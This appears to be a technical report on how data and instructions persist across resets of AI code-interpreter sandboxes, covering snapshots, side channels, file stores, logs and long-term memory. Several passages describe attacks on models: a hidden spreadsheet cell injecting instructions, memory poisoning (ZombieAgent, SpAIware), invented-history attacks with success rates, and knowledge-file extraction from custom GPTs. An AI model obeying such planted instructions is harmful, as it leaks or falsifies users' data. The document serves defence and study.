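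AWS advises customers to grant an interpreter only the permissions they intend, and never more than the users who can run it have. Its example allows an interpreter to read and write files in a single storage bucket, which would still expose every customer's payroll if the operator kept it all there. Sonrai recommends putting regular access behind a fixed function that the operator controls. The salary application could then request only the spreadsheet for the current task, and the sandbox would never hold credentials for the rest.

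### Traces in processors and GPUs

Processors keep traces of recent work in caches and in predictors, which guess what a program will do next. Another program can't read these traces directly, but it may be able to infer secrets from how quickly its own instructions run. These methods, called side channels, mostly threaten sandboxes that are running at the same time, because later work soon replaces the traces of a destroyed sandbox.

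Simultaneous multithreading makes side channels easier to exploit. It lets one processor core run two streams of instructions at once, so two customers' sandboxes could share the core's fastest caches. Firecracker strongly recommends turning it off on hosts that serve several tenants. Firecracker relies on the kernels and the processor's firmware to defend against side-channel attacks and adds no defences of its own, so two providers that use it can offer quite different protection.

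AWS avoids most of this sharing on EC2. According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, two customers' instances never use the same core at the same time. Most instances keep their cores for as long as they run. Customers on cheaper "burstable" instances can use the same core in turn, and AWS removes the previous instance's state at each switch. These statements are about EC2 instances, so they don't establish how AWS assigns cores to the microVMs behind its code interpreter.

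Researchers still find new gaps. In September 2025, a team at ETH Zurich published VMScape, an attack on many AMD processors and some older Intel ones. Code in a virtual machine could influence the processor's later predictions for QEMU, the host program running that machine, and use them to read secrets from QEMU's memory. In response, Linux developers made the kernel clear the predictor before returning from a virtual machine to such a program. Firecracker replaces QEMU, as Agache and colleagues explain, so the demonstration doesn't apply to it directly. It still shows why a host needs current patches even if it destroys every sandbox correctly.

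In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in how some graphics processors (GPUs) handled local memory, a small, fast area that a program uses while it runs. The GPUs didn't clear this area between programs, so another program on the same GPU could read what the last one had left, much as users of shared computers could read old scratch space around 1970.

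Trail of Bits used the flaw to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user. One AMD card leaked about 5.5 megabytes each time the GPU ran a program, or about 181 megabytes for each question to a model with 7 billion parameters. The flaw affected GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. Trail of Bits didn't find it in the Nvidia, Intel and Arm devices it tested. Apple fixed it in its newest chips at the time, Qualcomm and Imagination released fixes for some products, and AMD planned a driver mode that would clear local memory between programs.

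A code interpreter without a GPU can't leak the manager's spreadsheet through LeftoverLocals. Her provider still has to clear the host's ordinary memory, handle swapping and disk keys properly, and defend against processor side channels. The language model that processes her question normally runs on GPUs or similar chips, but destroying her sandbox doesn't affect those machines.

InfoQ (2026) reported in August that AWS had added an option to AgentCore Runtime that runs agents on EC2 instances, including ones with GPUs, for up to 14 days. Several agents can work on the same host and share a directory. EC2 clears memory between instances, but not while an instance is still running, so one agent's data could stay on the host for days after the agent has finished. AWS doesn't mention GPU memory when it describes this clearing, so an operator that processes payroll on a GPU should ask AWS when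 it clears that memory.

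## Pausing, snapshots and restored sessions

Many providers now save an idle sandbox, shut it down, and restart it from the saved copy, or snapshot, when the next request arrives. This frees the memory the sandbox would otherwise occupy and spares the user from waiting for a rebuild. The payroll manager can then go to lunch without losing her loaded table, but when her idle timer runs out, the provider may be storing the salaries rather than deleting them.

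### How a host saves and restarts a sandbox

Suppose the manager stops work at 12:00 in a microVM with a 15-minute idle limit. At 12:15, the host starts to save it:

1. The host freezes the microVM, so that nothing changes during the copying.
2. It copies the disk.
3. If the snapshot is to include running programs, it also copies the memory and the processor's state.
4. It writes the copy to storage and frees the machine for other work.
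5. When the manager asks her next question, a host loads the copy, and every program continues from where it stopped.

AWS demonstrated this with Lambda MicroVMs, a sandbox service (InfoQ, June 2026). After a test application sat idle for 15 minutes, AWS saved its memory and disk, then restored it when the next request arrived.

A host can also skip the third step and later reboot the sandbox from its saved disk. E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes for AI agents, saves files and memory by default but also offers file-only snapshots. In the earlier example, a full snapshot restores all five changes made in the manager's session. A file-only snapshot loses the variable `staff`, the altered `read_csv` and the running file converter, but keeps the edited chart package and the tidied table in `/tmp`.

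Providers also take snapshots before any user arrives. To build a MicroVM image, AWS starts a fresh microVM, follows the operator's set-up instructions, launches the application and saves a snapshot. Every new MicroVM starts from that snapshot. According to *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021), a paper about AWS Lambda, loading and initializing a function's code frequently took up to 60 seconds, while restoring a snapshot could take as little as 4 milliseconds.

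E2B calls such a prepared starting point a template. Restoring a template is a thorough reset because the host saved it before any private data arrived, which is also why Groundhog's memory copies worked. Restoring a snapshot of the manager's session, however, brings the salaries back.

### The case for keeping idle sandboxes

AWS points out that people often leave a sandbox idle while they switch to another task or wait for a model. Suspending it during that time lowers the cost and keeps everything in place for when the user returns.

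The benefit grows with the length of the task. An agent that has worked for six hours may have installed packages, edited hundreds of files and started a database, and the conversation history alone isn't enough to recreate them. Snapshots also let people undo mistakes. E2B suggests taking one before a risky operation, such as running untrusted code, and starting a fresh sandbox from it if the operation fails.

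The drawback of saving sessions is that private data stays in storage for longer. Anthropic's 30-day window for restoring a container is one of the more limited examples. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that E2B keeps snapshots until somebody deletes them. Modal sets a different retention period for each of three kinds of snapshot (*Snapshots*). Vercel automatically saves a sandbox's files whenever the sandbox stops, unless the operator has chosen a non-persistent one.

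| Service | What it saves | When it saves | How long the copy lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Files and memory, or files only | On a pause, a timeout set to pause, or request | Until somebody deletes it |
| AWS Lambda MicroVMs | Disk and memory | After an idle period or on request | Restorable until the operator ends the MicroVM or its time limit for suspension runs out |
| Vercel | Files | At every stop by default, or on request | Until it expires or somebody deletes it |
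| Modal, whole file system | Files | On request | Until somebody deletes it |
| Modal, one directory | Files | On request | 30 days after last use |
| Modal, memory | A running sandbox's memory | On request | 7 days after creation |

By default, Vercel's snapshots also remain after the sandbox is deleted. The manager's spreadsheet can still be in a snapshot even after an operator deletes her sandbox and checks that it is no longer listed. A deletion routine for Vercel therefore has to include a separate check for snapshots.

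On other services, what survives depends on the product or command the operator chooses. Azure Sandboxes, Microsoft's alternative to dynamic sessions, can suspend memory or disk, take snapshots, and suspend or delete themselves automatically, so an operator that switches to them has to decide what should happen to idle data. Cloudflare's snapshots, which are in public beta, save a sandbox's files and can be used to start the same sandbox or a new one. On Daytona, stopping an ordinary sandbox clears its memory but keeps its files, while stopping one with a GPU deletes the whole sandbox.

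### Secrets and altered programs in a snapshot

A restored session contains whatever data it held when the host saved it. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* points out that a snapshot writes secrets to storage that were previously held only in memory. If the manager's sandbox held a token for the staff database at 12:15, the snapshot now contains a copy.

A snapshot can also preserve a fault. Suppose the manager notices that her totals are wrong because of the altered `read_csv`. She closes the application, waits an hour and opens it again, expecting a fresh start. If the provider restores a full snapshot, the altered function remains in memory and her totals are still wrong. Malicious code would survive in the same way, unless the host took the snapshot before the code arrived.

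Deleting something from the live sandbox doesn't delete it from earlier snapshots. If the manager finds at 14:00 that she uploaded the wrong spreadsheet and deletes it, the 12:15 snapshot still contains it. An operator that restores that snapshot after a crash at 15:00 would unintentionally undo her deletion.

Sharing a snapshot gives other people whatever was in memory when it was taken. E2B suggests that one user can configure an environment and let others start from that exact state. Suppose the manager fixes the number format and installs a chart package, and the operator then offers her set-up to the whole company. If she had already loaded the payroll, every colleague's sandbox would start with `staff` in memory, even though no code had escaped from any sandbox. E2B's templates are safer for this purpose because E2B restarts the operating system before it captures the prepared program.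 The restart removes leftover set-up processes, but not files written during set-up.

Erasing a secret just before the host saves a snapshot keeps it out of the saved copy. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* describes a Linux feature that lets a program mark pages of its memory for erasure. The kernel fills those pages with zeros when the virtual machine suspends, and the program fetches the secret again when it resumes. On Lambda MicroVMs, operators can run their own code when a sandbox suspends, and could use it to remove tokens. Like the cleaning routines described earlier, both methods depend on somebody knowing where the secrets are, so they can miss a token that a model-written script has copied into an ordinary variable.

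### Random numbers that repeat

Most programs get random numbers from a generator, which starts from an unpredictable value called a seed and calculates each new number from its internal state. Two generators with the same state produce the same numbers. A memory snapshot copies this state, so sandboxes restored from the same snapshot can produce identical "random" values when they should produce different ones.

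Suppose the salary application loads its libraries and seeds its generator, and the host then takes a snapshot. The provider starts one sandbox from it for the manager and another for the warehouse supervisor. Each sandbox creates a 128-bit token for a private download link. If the saved state is *s* and the generator calculates its next output as *G*(*s*), then

token<sub>manager</sub> = *G*(*s*) = token<sub>supervisor</sub>.

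If nothing reseeds the generators and both sandboxes draw the same number of values, their tokens will match. Two independent tokens would match with probability 2<sup>−128</sup>, or about 3 in 10<sup>39</sup>. If 1,000 sandboxes started from the snapshot in this way, they would all have the same token, whereas the chance of any match among 1,000 independent tokens is about 1.5 in 10<sup>33</sup>. If the application finds files by token alone, the supervisor's link might open the manager's chart. A developer who checked only one sandbox would not notice the problem, because a single token looks random.

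In *When Good Randomness Goes Bad*, Ristenpart and Yilek (2010) showed that this happened in widely used software. They opened a browser in a virtual machine and took a full snapshot. They then restored it twice and visited a different secure website each time. To set up a secure connection, browsers at the time usually chose a secret value and sent it encrypted to the website. Both sides calculated the connection's encryption keys from that value and others sent unencrypted.

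Firefox sent the same secret to both websites in all three trials, on Windows and on Linux. Chrome did the same on Linux if it had visited a secure page before the snapshot. The first website's owner would therefore have known the secret protecting the second connection, which might have been to a bank. In Firefox, moving the mouse by 100 pixels after each restore prevented the fault by adding fresh randomness, but a code interpreter has no mouse to provide it.

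Web servers could lose even more. Ristenpart and Yilek recovered the private signing key of an Apache web server that used DSA, a digital signature method. For each signature, the server needs a new random number *k*. From *k* it calculates a public value *r*, and from its private key *x* and a fingerprint *h* of the message it calculates

*s* = (*h* + *xr*) / *k*,

where all the arithmetic is modulo a public prime number. If the server uses the same *k* for two different messages, *r* is also the same, and anyone who has both signatures can calculate

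*k* = (*h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>2</sub>) / (*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>2</sub>) and then *x* = (*s*<sub>1</sub>*k* − *h*<sub>1</sub>) / *r*.

With *x*, an attacker can impersonate the server.

Ristenpart and Yilek used full snapshots and didn't expect disk-only ones to cause the same faults, because restarting from disk reboots the system. The browsers they tested are long out of date, but *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) also found cases in which Linux's own random number generator produced the same sequence every time a virtual machine resumed from the same snapshot.

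### Telling a virtual machine that it is a copy

A restored program can't easily detect that it is running from a copy, because its memory is exactly as it was, so the host has to signal the change. Microsoft introduced the VM generation identifier for this purpose in the 2012 version of Hyper-V. It is a random 128-bit value that the host places where the guest's operating system can read it. The host changes the value when it restores, copies or clones the machine, or recovers it from a backup. When the value changes, the operating system can add fresh randomness to its random number generator. The value stays the same when the machine reboots, pauses and resumes, or moves to another host while running.

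Reseeding the operating system's generator isn't enough, however, because many programs take a seed from it once and then use their own, faster generator. After a restore, the operating system may have new randomness while the program continues from its copied state. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* concludes that a provider and its customer can both follow good practice and still end up with an insecure combination.

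The paper describes two remedies for Linux. A program can keep its generator's state in a page that the kernel wipes on suspension, then reseed if it finds zeros when it resumes. Or the kernel can provide a counter that goes up after each restore, and the hosting platform can hold back requests until every program watching the counter has acknowledged the change. Neither remedy helps if a program created its token before the snapshot and uses it afterwards.

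AWS's *Working with snapshots* warns that all MicroVMs from one image share any identifiers, secrets or random seeds created during the build. It advises operators to create these values after each MicroVM starts and to use random number generators that read from the operating system. AWS also supplies a version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, modified to work safely with snapshots. For Lambda functions that start from snapshots, AWS's *Handling uniqueness with Lambda SnapStart* adds that Rust programs using one common random number generator have to reseed it explicitly.

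An operator can't fully apply this advice to a code interpreter, because the model writes the code. In Python, the `secrets` module reads from the operating system, but the `random` module keeps its own state from the moment a program imports it. If the provider saved its template after importing `random`, two auditors in separate sandboxes could each draw a random sample from the same staff list and get the same 20 employees. They might take the match as independent confirmation. The provider could prevent this by reseeding `random` and any similar libraries whenever it starts a sandbox from the template.

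### Parts restored to different times

An agent's work is usually spread over several systems. Its conversation may be on the operator's server, its files in a sandbox and its results in a customer's database. A snapshot covers only some of these. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu and colleagues, who are not the group that tested deleted ChatGPT conversations, represent the state after a restore as

*X* = (*C*, *ρ*, *W*<sub>r</sub>).

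*C* is the saved parts of the agent as they were when the snapshot was taken. *ρ* is the unsaved parts, which may have kept running, restarted from an older state or come from another source. *W*<sub>r</sub> is the outside world at the time of the restore, which the restore didn't roll back. Even when each part is correct, the combination can be one that would never have occurred without the restore.

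Wu and colleagues identify five ways in which this can go wrong. In the salary application, they might look like this:

- **Missing internal state:** The agent's record says that it has checked the spreadsheet for errors. The snapshot didn't include the spreadsheet, and the sandbox loads the original, unchecked version.
- **Inconsistent saved parts:** The snapshot includes both the conversation and the files, but the conversation is from after a correction and the files are from before it.
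- **Changed outside world:** The agent restores a list of people entitled to see salaries. One of them left the company after the snapshot, but still receives the next report.
- **Different replay:** The agent checks a random sample of rows and finds an error, then crashes before recording it. After the restore, it draws another sample, finds no error and approves the file.
- **Forgotten outside effect:** The agent creates an access key for the staff database and crashes before noting it. After the restore it creates a second key, and nobody keeps track of the first.

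To find out how common these failures are, Wu and colleagues tested five systems. LangGraph and CrewAI, two toolkits for building agents, save the conversation and the progress of a task. The agents Hermes and Cline save project files. E2B saves a sandbox's files and memory. Each system carried out the same 347 tasks, for a total of 1,735 runs. Of these tasks, 241 came from TerminalBench, which tests command-line work, and 106 came from AgentBench, which includes database tasks and a simulated household.

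In each run, the researchers chose a saved point at random, restored it with the system's own method, and repeated the later work where necessary. AI agents worked out which parts of each run depended on others, proposed possible failures, and tested them by restoring saved points. A manual check of all the runs found that 98.7% of the reported failures were real and that the agents had missed 0.1% of the real ones. The table gives the share of runs with each failure.

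| System | Missing internal state | Inconsistent saved parts | Changed outside world | Different replay | Forgotten outside effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86.5% | 0% | 28.5% | 65.7% | 4.9% |
| CrewAI | 94.5% | 0% | 0% | 79.5% | 2.0% |
| Hermes | 73.2% | 69.2% | 12.7% | 63.4% | 3.2% |
| Cline | 81.8% | 71.8% | 0% | 79.3% | 1.2% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 15.9% | 50.4% | 0.3% |
| All runs | 67.2% | 28.2% | 11.4% | 67.7% | 2.3% |

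E2B had neither of the two internal failures because it saves files and memory at the same moment. Hermes and Cline often combined files from one time with a conversation from another. Cline lets users restore the two separately. This helps users keep the discussion while undoing the edits, but the conversation may then contain a test result for files that no longer exist.

These percentages measure hazards, not successful attacks. Wu and colleagues defined security relevance broadly, as any difference that could make a task fail or alter its outcome. They warn against using the figures to rank the systems, which save at different times. E2B, for instance, has no automatic schedule, so the researchers took a snapshot after every completed tool call. An operator that saved less often might get different results.

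Still, some of the hazards are exploitable. The researchers sampled 30 of the failures and successfully attacked all 30, assuming the agent had loaded a malicious set of instructions. In three more detailed demonstrations, an agent released software as verified when it contained malware, set up mail forwarding on a real mailbox instead of a test one, and paid an invoice twice on a single approval. Nobody had tampered with a snapshot in any of these cases.

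The rate for forgotten outside effects is low mostly because few of the tasks changed anything outside the test environment. Wu and colleagues therefore built 96 workflows that did, and forced a crash between each outside action and the agent's record of it. When the agent acted first and recorded afterwards, 90 workflows repeated the action after the restore. When it recorded first, 93 skipped the action even though it had never happened. Changing the order doesn't solve the problem, so the outside service has to help, for example by recognizing a repeated request from its reference number.

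### Keeping files and processes together

Saving files and memory together prevents the internal failures, but it can be slow. For *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) ran E2B's software on their own machines and found that saving a sandbox took 1,072 milliseconds on average and restoring it took 425. The delay matters for agents that try many approaches to a problem and return to an earlier state whenever one fails. In their tests on software-repair tasks, saving and restoring took 41.5% of the total time with E2B.

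DeltaBox is faster because it saves only what has changed. In these tasks, a typical step changed about 12% of the process's memory and 0.005% of the files. DeltaBox waits until the agent has finished an action and is waiting for the model's reply. It then does the following:

1. It freezes the layer of the file system that holds the latest changes and puts an empty layer on top for new ones.
2. It makes a frozen copy of the agent's process, which shares all unchanged memory with the running one.
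3. It writes a more durable copy of the process to disk in the background.
4. It makes the saved point available for restoring only after it has captured both the files and the process.

To restore, DeltaBox switches to the matching file layers and starts a new process from the frozen copy. The process receives no commands until both steps are complete, so it can't act on files from the wrong time. Saving took 10.83 milliseconds, all of it during the wait for the model. Restoring took 1.86 milliseconds, or 9.29 if DeltaBox had already discarded the frozen copy and had to use the one on disk. Across 12 recorded searches, saving and restoring accounted for 1–2% of the total time.

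DeltaBox's speed depends on limiting what it restores. It runs several attempts at a task inside one virtual machine. The attempts share the machine's kernel, all files outside the task's own folder, and a program that handles network connections. DeltaBox restores none of these. If the manager's script wrote its tidied table to `/tmp` and the task's folder was elsewhere, returning to an earlier point would leave the table there. DeltaBox also doesn't undo changes to outside services. It is meant to separate attempts at one user's task, so different customers would still need separate virtual machines.

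DeltaBox's layers also make deletion harder. If the manager deletes her spreadsheet after a saved point, it disappears from her current files but remains in the frozen layer below, because a later restore might need it. DeltaBox eventually removes old saved points to free space, but only if the agent can no longer return to them and nothing later depends on them. To erase the spreadsheet immediately, an operator would have to discard every saved point that includes it.

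### Undoing changes in a remote database

Suppose an agent raises 40 salaries in the staff database and writes a report about it in its sandbox. The manager spots a mistake and restores the previous snapshot. This removes the report but doesn't undo the raises, because the database is outside the sandbox. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by treating files, processes and remote changes as a single saved state, called a statepoint.

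Most remote services don't let a customer save and restore them, so Planarian records how to reverse each change. The agent's database requests pass through a program that does this. If a request raises salaries, for example, the program first copies the affected rows with the old salaries, and after the raise it records which rows changed. The database runs the copy, the raise and the record as a single transaction, so either all three take effect or none does. When Planarian creates a statepoint, it freezes the sandbox, saves the files and processes, and notes its position in the list of requests.

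To return to a statepoint, Planarian stops the sandbox, reverses the later database changes from newest to oldest, restores the files and then restarts the processes. In 50 database tasks, saving after every request added 3% to the total time, although the requests themselves took 1.3 times as long. On command-line tasks the overhead was 1%, compared with 20% for ordinary full snapshots. The overhead is low partly because Planarian does much of its saving while the agent waits for the model.

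Planarian's prototype can reverse only supported changes to SQL databases and refuses requests that it can't reverse. If an agent splits its work into parallel branches, the new branch loses access to any service that can only reverse changes, because one branch could otherwise undo the other's work. Planarian also assumes that nobody else is changing the same data. If a payroll clerk corrected one of the 40 salaries after the raise, restoring the old rows could overwrite the correction. Company databases often have several users, so this assumption may fail where people most want to be able to undo changes.

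Reversing a change also requires keeping the old data. Planarian's copies of the affected rows contain salaries too, so an operator that wants to erase the salaries has to include those copies in its deletion routine.

Planarian leaves the agent's conversation unchanged so that the agent remembers what it tried and why it failed. In the game Mario, an agent that could return to earlier statepoints scored 15 times as high within 100 steps as one that couldn't. However, an agent that keeps its conversation could rely on test results for files that Planarian has since replaced. Planarian therefore adds a notice of the restore and a description of the restored state. The agent has to interpret that notice correctly.

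## What lies outside the sandbox and returns after a reset

A reset applies only to the sandbox, so the salaries may still be in a file store, a log or a saved conversation after the manager's session ends. This is true even if the provider stops every process, overwrites the memory, destroys the disk's encryption key and keeps no snapshot. If the application loads the same spreadsheet into the next sandbox, anything harmful in it comes back. The reset also doesn't affect any copies of her chart that the manager has already emailed.

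### Copies in file stores and logs

In an application built on Anthropic's developer tool, the manager's spreadsheet normally reaches the sandbox from the Files API, which stores files that operators upload once and use in many requests. Her chart is saved there too. According to Anthropic's *Files API*, a file stays in the store until somebody deletes it or it expires. The operator can set an expiry of between one hour and 90 days, but only when uploading the file. Because Claude creates the chart, it apparently has no expiry and could outlast the sandbox by years.

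Anthropic describes a file's expiry time as "not a guaranteed-deletion control". After that time, requests for the file fail, but Anthropic may keep the contents for a limited period for safety review. The file's name and size stay visible to the operator for up to 30 days, and a name such as `redundancies_march.xlsx` can itself be sensitive. Deleting a file makes it unavailable sooner, although a request already in progress may continue to use it. Anthropic then erases the file under its general retention policy.

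Like containers, files in the store belong to a workspace, not to a user. The warehouse supervisor's new sandbox starts without the manager's salary spreadsheet, but Anthropic will load it if the application mistakenly attaches her file identifier to his request. Anthropic doesn't let anyone download an uploaded file directly, but this gives little protection here because code in the sandbox can save a copy of the spreadsheet as output, which the operator can download.

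Anthropic recommends that operators give each customer a separate workspace. That would prevent other companies from accessing Northfield's files, but the manager and the supervisor both work for Northfield, so the application still has to check which of them owns a file.

Logs can hold separate copies of any rows that the script printed, and those copies remain after the operator deletes the spreadsheet. Anthropic deletes developers' inputs and outputs within 30 days, unless it needs them for longer to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law, or the customer has agreed to different terms. Customers with zero data retention usually avoid such logs, but Anthropic requires them to turn retention on in any workspace where they want to use certain "covered models". Switching the salary application to one of those models could therefore create a log that didn't exist before.

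The operator also has copies, partly because OpenAI strongly recommends that operators treat containers as temporary and store all data related to the tool on their own systems. An operator that does this keeps the spreadsheet, the chart and the conversation on its own servers, where OpenAI's timer doesn't apply. The operator's error logs and backups may contain them too.

### A court order that suspended deletion

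Providers' deletion promises usually make an exception for legal duties. In 2025 that exception came to cover most of ChatGPT's consumer accounts.

The New York Times and other news organizations were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve all its output logs. The news organizations asked again, and on 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), Wang ordered OpenAI to keep "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI challenged the order, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it on 26 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

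According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order affected users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and developers who used OpenAI's models without a zero data retention agreement. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or developers' requests under such an agreement.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025 under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the two sides negotiated and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts associated with web domains that the news organizations had identified.

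OpenAI says the remaining data comes from April to September 2025 and that only a small legal and security team can access it. The data starts before the 13 May order, probably because OpenAI takes up to 30 days to erase a deleted chat, so some chats from April still existed when the order was made.

Suppose a payroll manager in Ohio analysed her spreadsheet in ChatGPT Plus and deleted the chat on 1 June 2025. The chat would have disappeared from her account immediately, and OpenAI would normally have erased it by 1 July. Under the order, OpenAI instead had to move the chat's output into separate storage. The September agreement would have allowed OpenAI to delete that output if she had made the same requests from Manchester, but not from Ohio.

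The order concerned output logs, so it covered ChatGPT's answers, including any salaries quoted in them. Neither the order nor the later agreement mentions files in code interpreter containers, so the case isn't evidence that OpenAI kept anyone's spreadsheet.

In July 2026 the news organizations asked the court to penalize OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. This is only an accusation, but it shows that a provider can face legal trouble for deleting data as well as for keeping it.

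### The same file in a new sandbox

OpenAI automatically copies input files into the container, so a new sandbox can receive the same file that caused trouble in the old one. If a container expires, OpenAI tells operators to create a new one and upload the files again, which is what most users want.

Suppose the manager got her spreadsheet from a payroll contractor, and a hidden cell tells any AI model that reads it to leave the directors out of every total. This is a prompt injection, a piece of text that the model should treat as data but may follow as an instruction. The model writes a script that skips the directors, and the sandbox runs it correctly. The manager notices that the totals are too low and tries to start again:

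1. She waits for the sandbox to expire and repeats her question in the same conversation. The application loads the same spreadsheet into a new sandbox, hidden cell included.
2. She removes the cell and uploads a corrected spreadsheet. But the first script printed the cell's text, which is still in the conversation. The model receives it again with her next question and may follow it again.
3. She opens a new conversation and uploads the corrected spreadsheet there. If the assistant saved the instruction in its long-term memory, the new conversation may start with it.

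The sandbox was clean at the start of every attempt. To get rid of the instruction, she needs to correct the file, start a new conversation and check the assistant's memory. If she skips any of these steps, the instruction could come back.

An application can put a bad spreadsheet back into every new container without its operator noticing. Anthropic preloads attached files, so this will probably happen if the application resends the whole conversation, including the original file reference. Removing the file from the screen doesn't prevent this if the application still sends the file's identifier.

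### Instructions saved in long-term memory

Long-term memory lets an assistant save details from one conversation and use them in later ones. With it, a manager doesn't have to explain every month that her company's financial year starts in April. The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024) reports that OpenAI introduced the feature for ChatGPT in February 2024 and had extended it to the Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise plans by September. However, the assistant can also save instructions written by someone other than the user.

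*ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, describes an attack in which a user gave ChatGPT a file with hidden instructions that made ChatGPT write the attacker's rules into its memory. After the user shared the file once, ChatGPT carried out the rules before answering any message, even in a new chat. In the main demonstration, the rules made ChatGPT send the user's private data to the attacker.

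Radware also changed a medical history stored in ChatGPT's memory, which led to harmful medical advice. An attack like this doesn't need to send data out, so blocking outbound connections wouldn't stop it. Destroying the sandbox wouldn't remove the false history, because it is stored outside the sandbox.

Radware reported the attack on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Radware doesn't describe the fix or say whether OpenAI also removed malicious rules already in users' memories.

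In 2024 Johann Rehberger, who had found the shared container behind custom GPTs, used a web page to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory through its Mac app. ChatGPT then sent the user's later conversations to his server. OpenAI released a fix in September 2024, but Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* reports that the fix only blocked the route used to send the data out. Websites and documents could still be used to plant false memories. OpenAI had closed Rehberger's earlier report about such memories as a model safety issue, not a security flaw. He advised users to review their saved memories regularly and delete anything suspicious.

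Coding agents can have the same weakness. Cisco found a way to alter the memory of Anthropic's Claude Code so that the changes carried over into every project and session, even after the computer restarted. Anthropic changed the agent's standing instructions in version 2.1.50 to remove the capability the attack relied on.

### A false history in a restored environment

In *CIBER*, Ba, Li and Li (2026) measured how much a planted conversation affects a code interpreter. They tested six models in two open-source interpreters on 25 kinds of harmful task, such as listing sensitive files, running 30 tests of each kind. For the attack they call memory poisoning, they gave the model an invented history in which a user made a harmful request, the assistant complied, and the user praised the result. They then made another harmful request. They counted an attack as successful only if checks inside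 the environment confirmed its effect.

Attacks that supplied an invented history from outside the sandbox succeeded 73.3% of the time on average, compared with 59.4% when the researchers put harmful instructions directly into the request. Leftovers in the sandbox are unlikely to explain the difference, because the test software reversed each harmful change it detected before the next test and replaced the whole container after every 30 tests.

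Ba and colleagues also ran GPT-3.5-Turbo in both interpreters. OpenInterpreter gives the model direct access to the computer's command line, with no safety filter. OpenCodeInterpreter scans code for forbidden operations, runs it in an isolated process and cleans the output.

| GPT-3.5-Turbo, share of attacks that succeeded | OpenInterpreter | OpenCodeInterpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions in the request | 67.5% | 62.0% |
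| Harmful request after an invented history | 87.1% | 66.9% |
| Malicious content in place of the tool's code or output | 69.6% | 72.4% |

Ba and colleagues say that process isolation and a more structured way of running code separate the new task from the poisoned history in OpenCodeInterpreter. The figures partly support this. The invented history raised the success rate by 19.6 percentage points in OpenInterpreter but only 4.9 in OpenCodeInterpreter. However, OpenCodeInterpreter also scans the code, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from isolation. Isolation gave no visible advantage when the malicious content came through the tool, although the researchers had to insert that content differently in the two interpreters.

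Even in the safer interpreter, about two-thirds of the attacks with a false history succeeded. The models tested are now old, and current ones may resist better. GPT-5-mini, the newest in the study, refused about a quarter of the requests that followed a false history, but 63.6% of the attacks on it still succeeded. The study assumes that the attacker has already planted the false history, so these figures don't measure how often that would happen in practice.

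### Reference files copied into every session

Sometimes the provider puts a copy of the sensitive file into each new sandbox, so a reset removes the file only until the next session. This happens with the reference files, or knowledge files, of the custom GPTs described earlier.

In *When GPT Spills the Tea*, Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied what users could take from such GPTs. They collected the public descriptions of 651,022 GPTs, of which 154,870 had knowledge files. To test whether users could download these files, they asked 450 randomly chosen GPTs from that group for their files.

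| Code interpreter | GPTs tested | GPTs that leaked original files | Files leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 296 | 284 (95.95%) | 1,177 of 1,266 |
| Off | 154 | 0 | 0 of 587 |

OpenAI had tried to prevent these leaks by letting only the builder download an original knowledge file. A user who tried got an error. But the interpreter could copy the file inside the sandbox, and the user could download the copy. Twelve GPTs with the interpreter switched on didn't leak their files. In six of them, a fault blocked every download, including those of the user's own files. The other six had instructions from their builders not to reveal the files.

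The zero in the second row applies only to downloads of complete original files. In the GPTs whose network traffic Shen and colleagues examined, a search tool that worked without the code interpreter exposed the text of 55.3% of the knowledge files. Switching off the interpreter therefore protected well against downloads of the original files, but it didn't make the files private.

The researchers also found that 83,208 GPTs had both knowledge files and the code interpreter. If the test result held for all of them, almost 80,000 would have been leaking files. The estimate is reasonable because the sample was random, although the descriptions date from July 2024. OpenAI acknowledged the report, but Shen and colleagues don't mention a fix.

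The human-resources application could repeat the mistake if its operator loaded a company's full pay table into every sandbox so that the model could answer questions about salary bands. A trainee could then ask the interpreter for the whole table, and giving each user a new sandbox wouldn't prevent it. An operator should load a file only if everyone who can use that session may read all of it. For salary bands, the operator could prepare a smaller table without individual salaries.

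### Requests that nobody can unsend

Suppose the manager's agent emails the chart to six department heads. She then notices that the directors are missing and restores an earlier copy of the sandbox. The restored sandbox contains no trace of the email, but the department heads still have it.

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a system that copies an agent's files before a risky command and restores them if the command fails. The system restored the files in all 20 tests of such failures. For requests already sent to other services, Yan proposes compensating actions, which are second requests that counteract the first. For example, if an agent starts a cloud server and a later check fails, the system has to tell the cloud company to shut the server down.

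How well this works depends on the action. Planarian, described in the previous section, can put old values back into a database. A company can ask for a mistaken payment back, but the recipient may refuse or have already spent it. The manager can send a correction and ask the department heads to delete the chart, but she can't make them forget the salaries. Having the agent ask for her approval before it sends anything would be more useful than any later reset.

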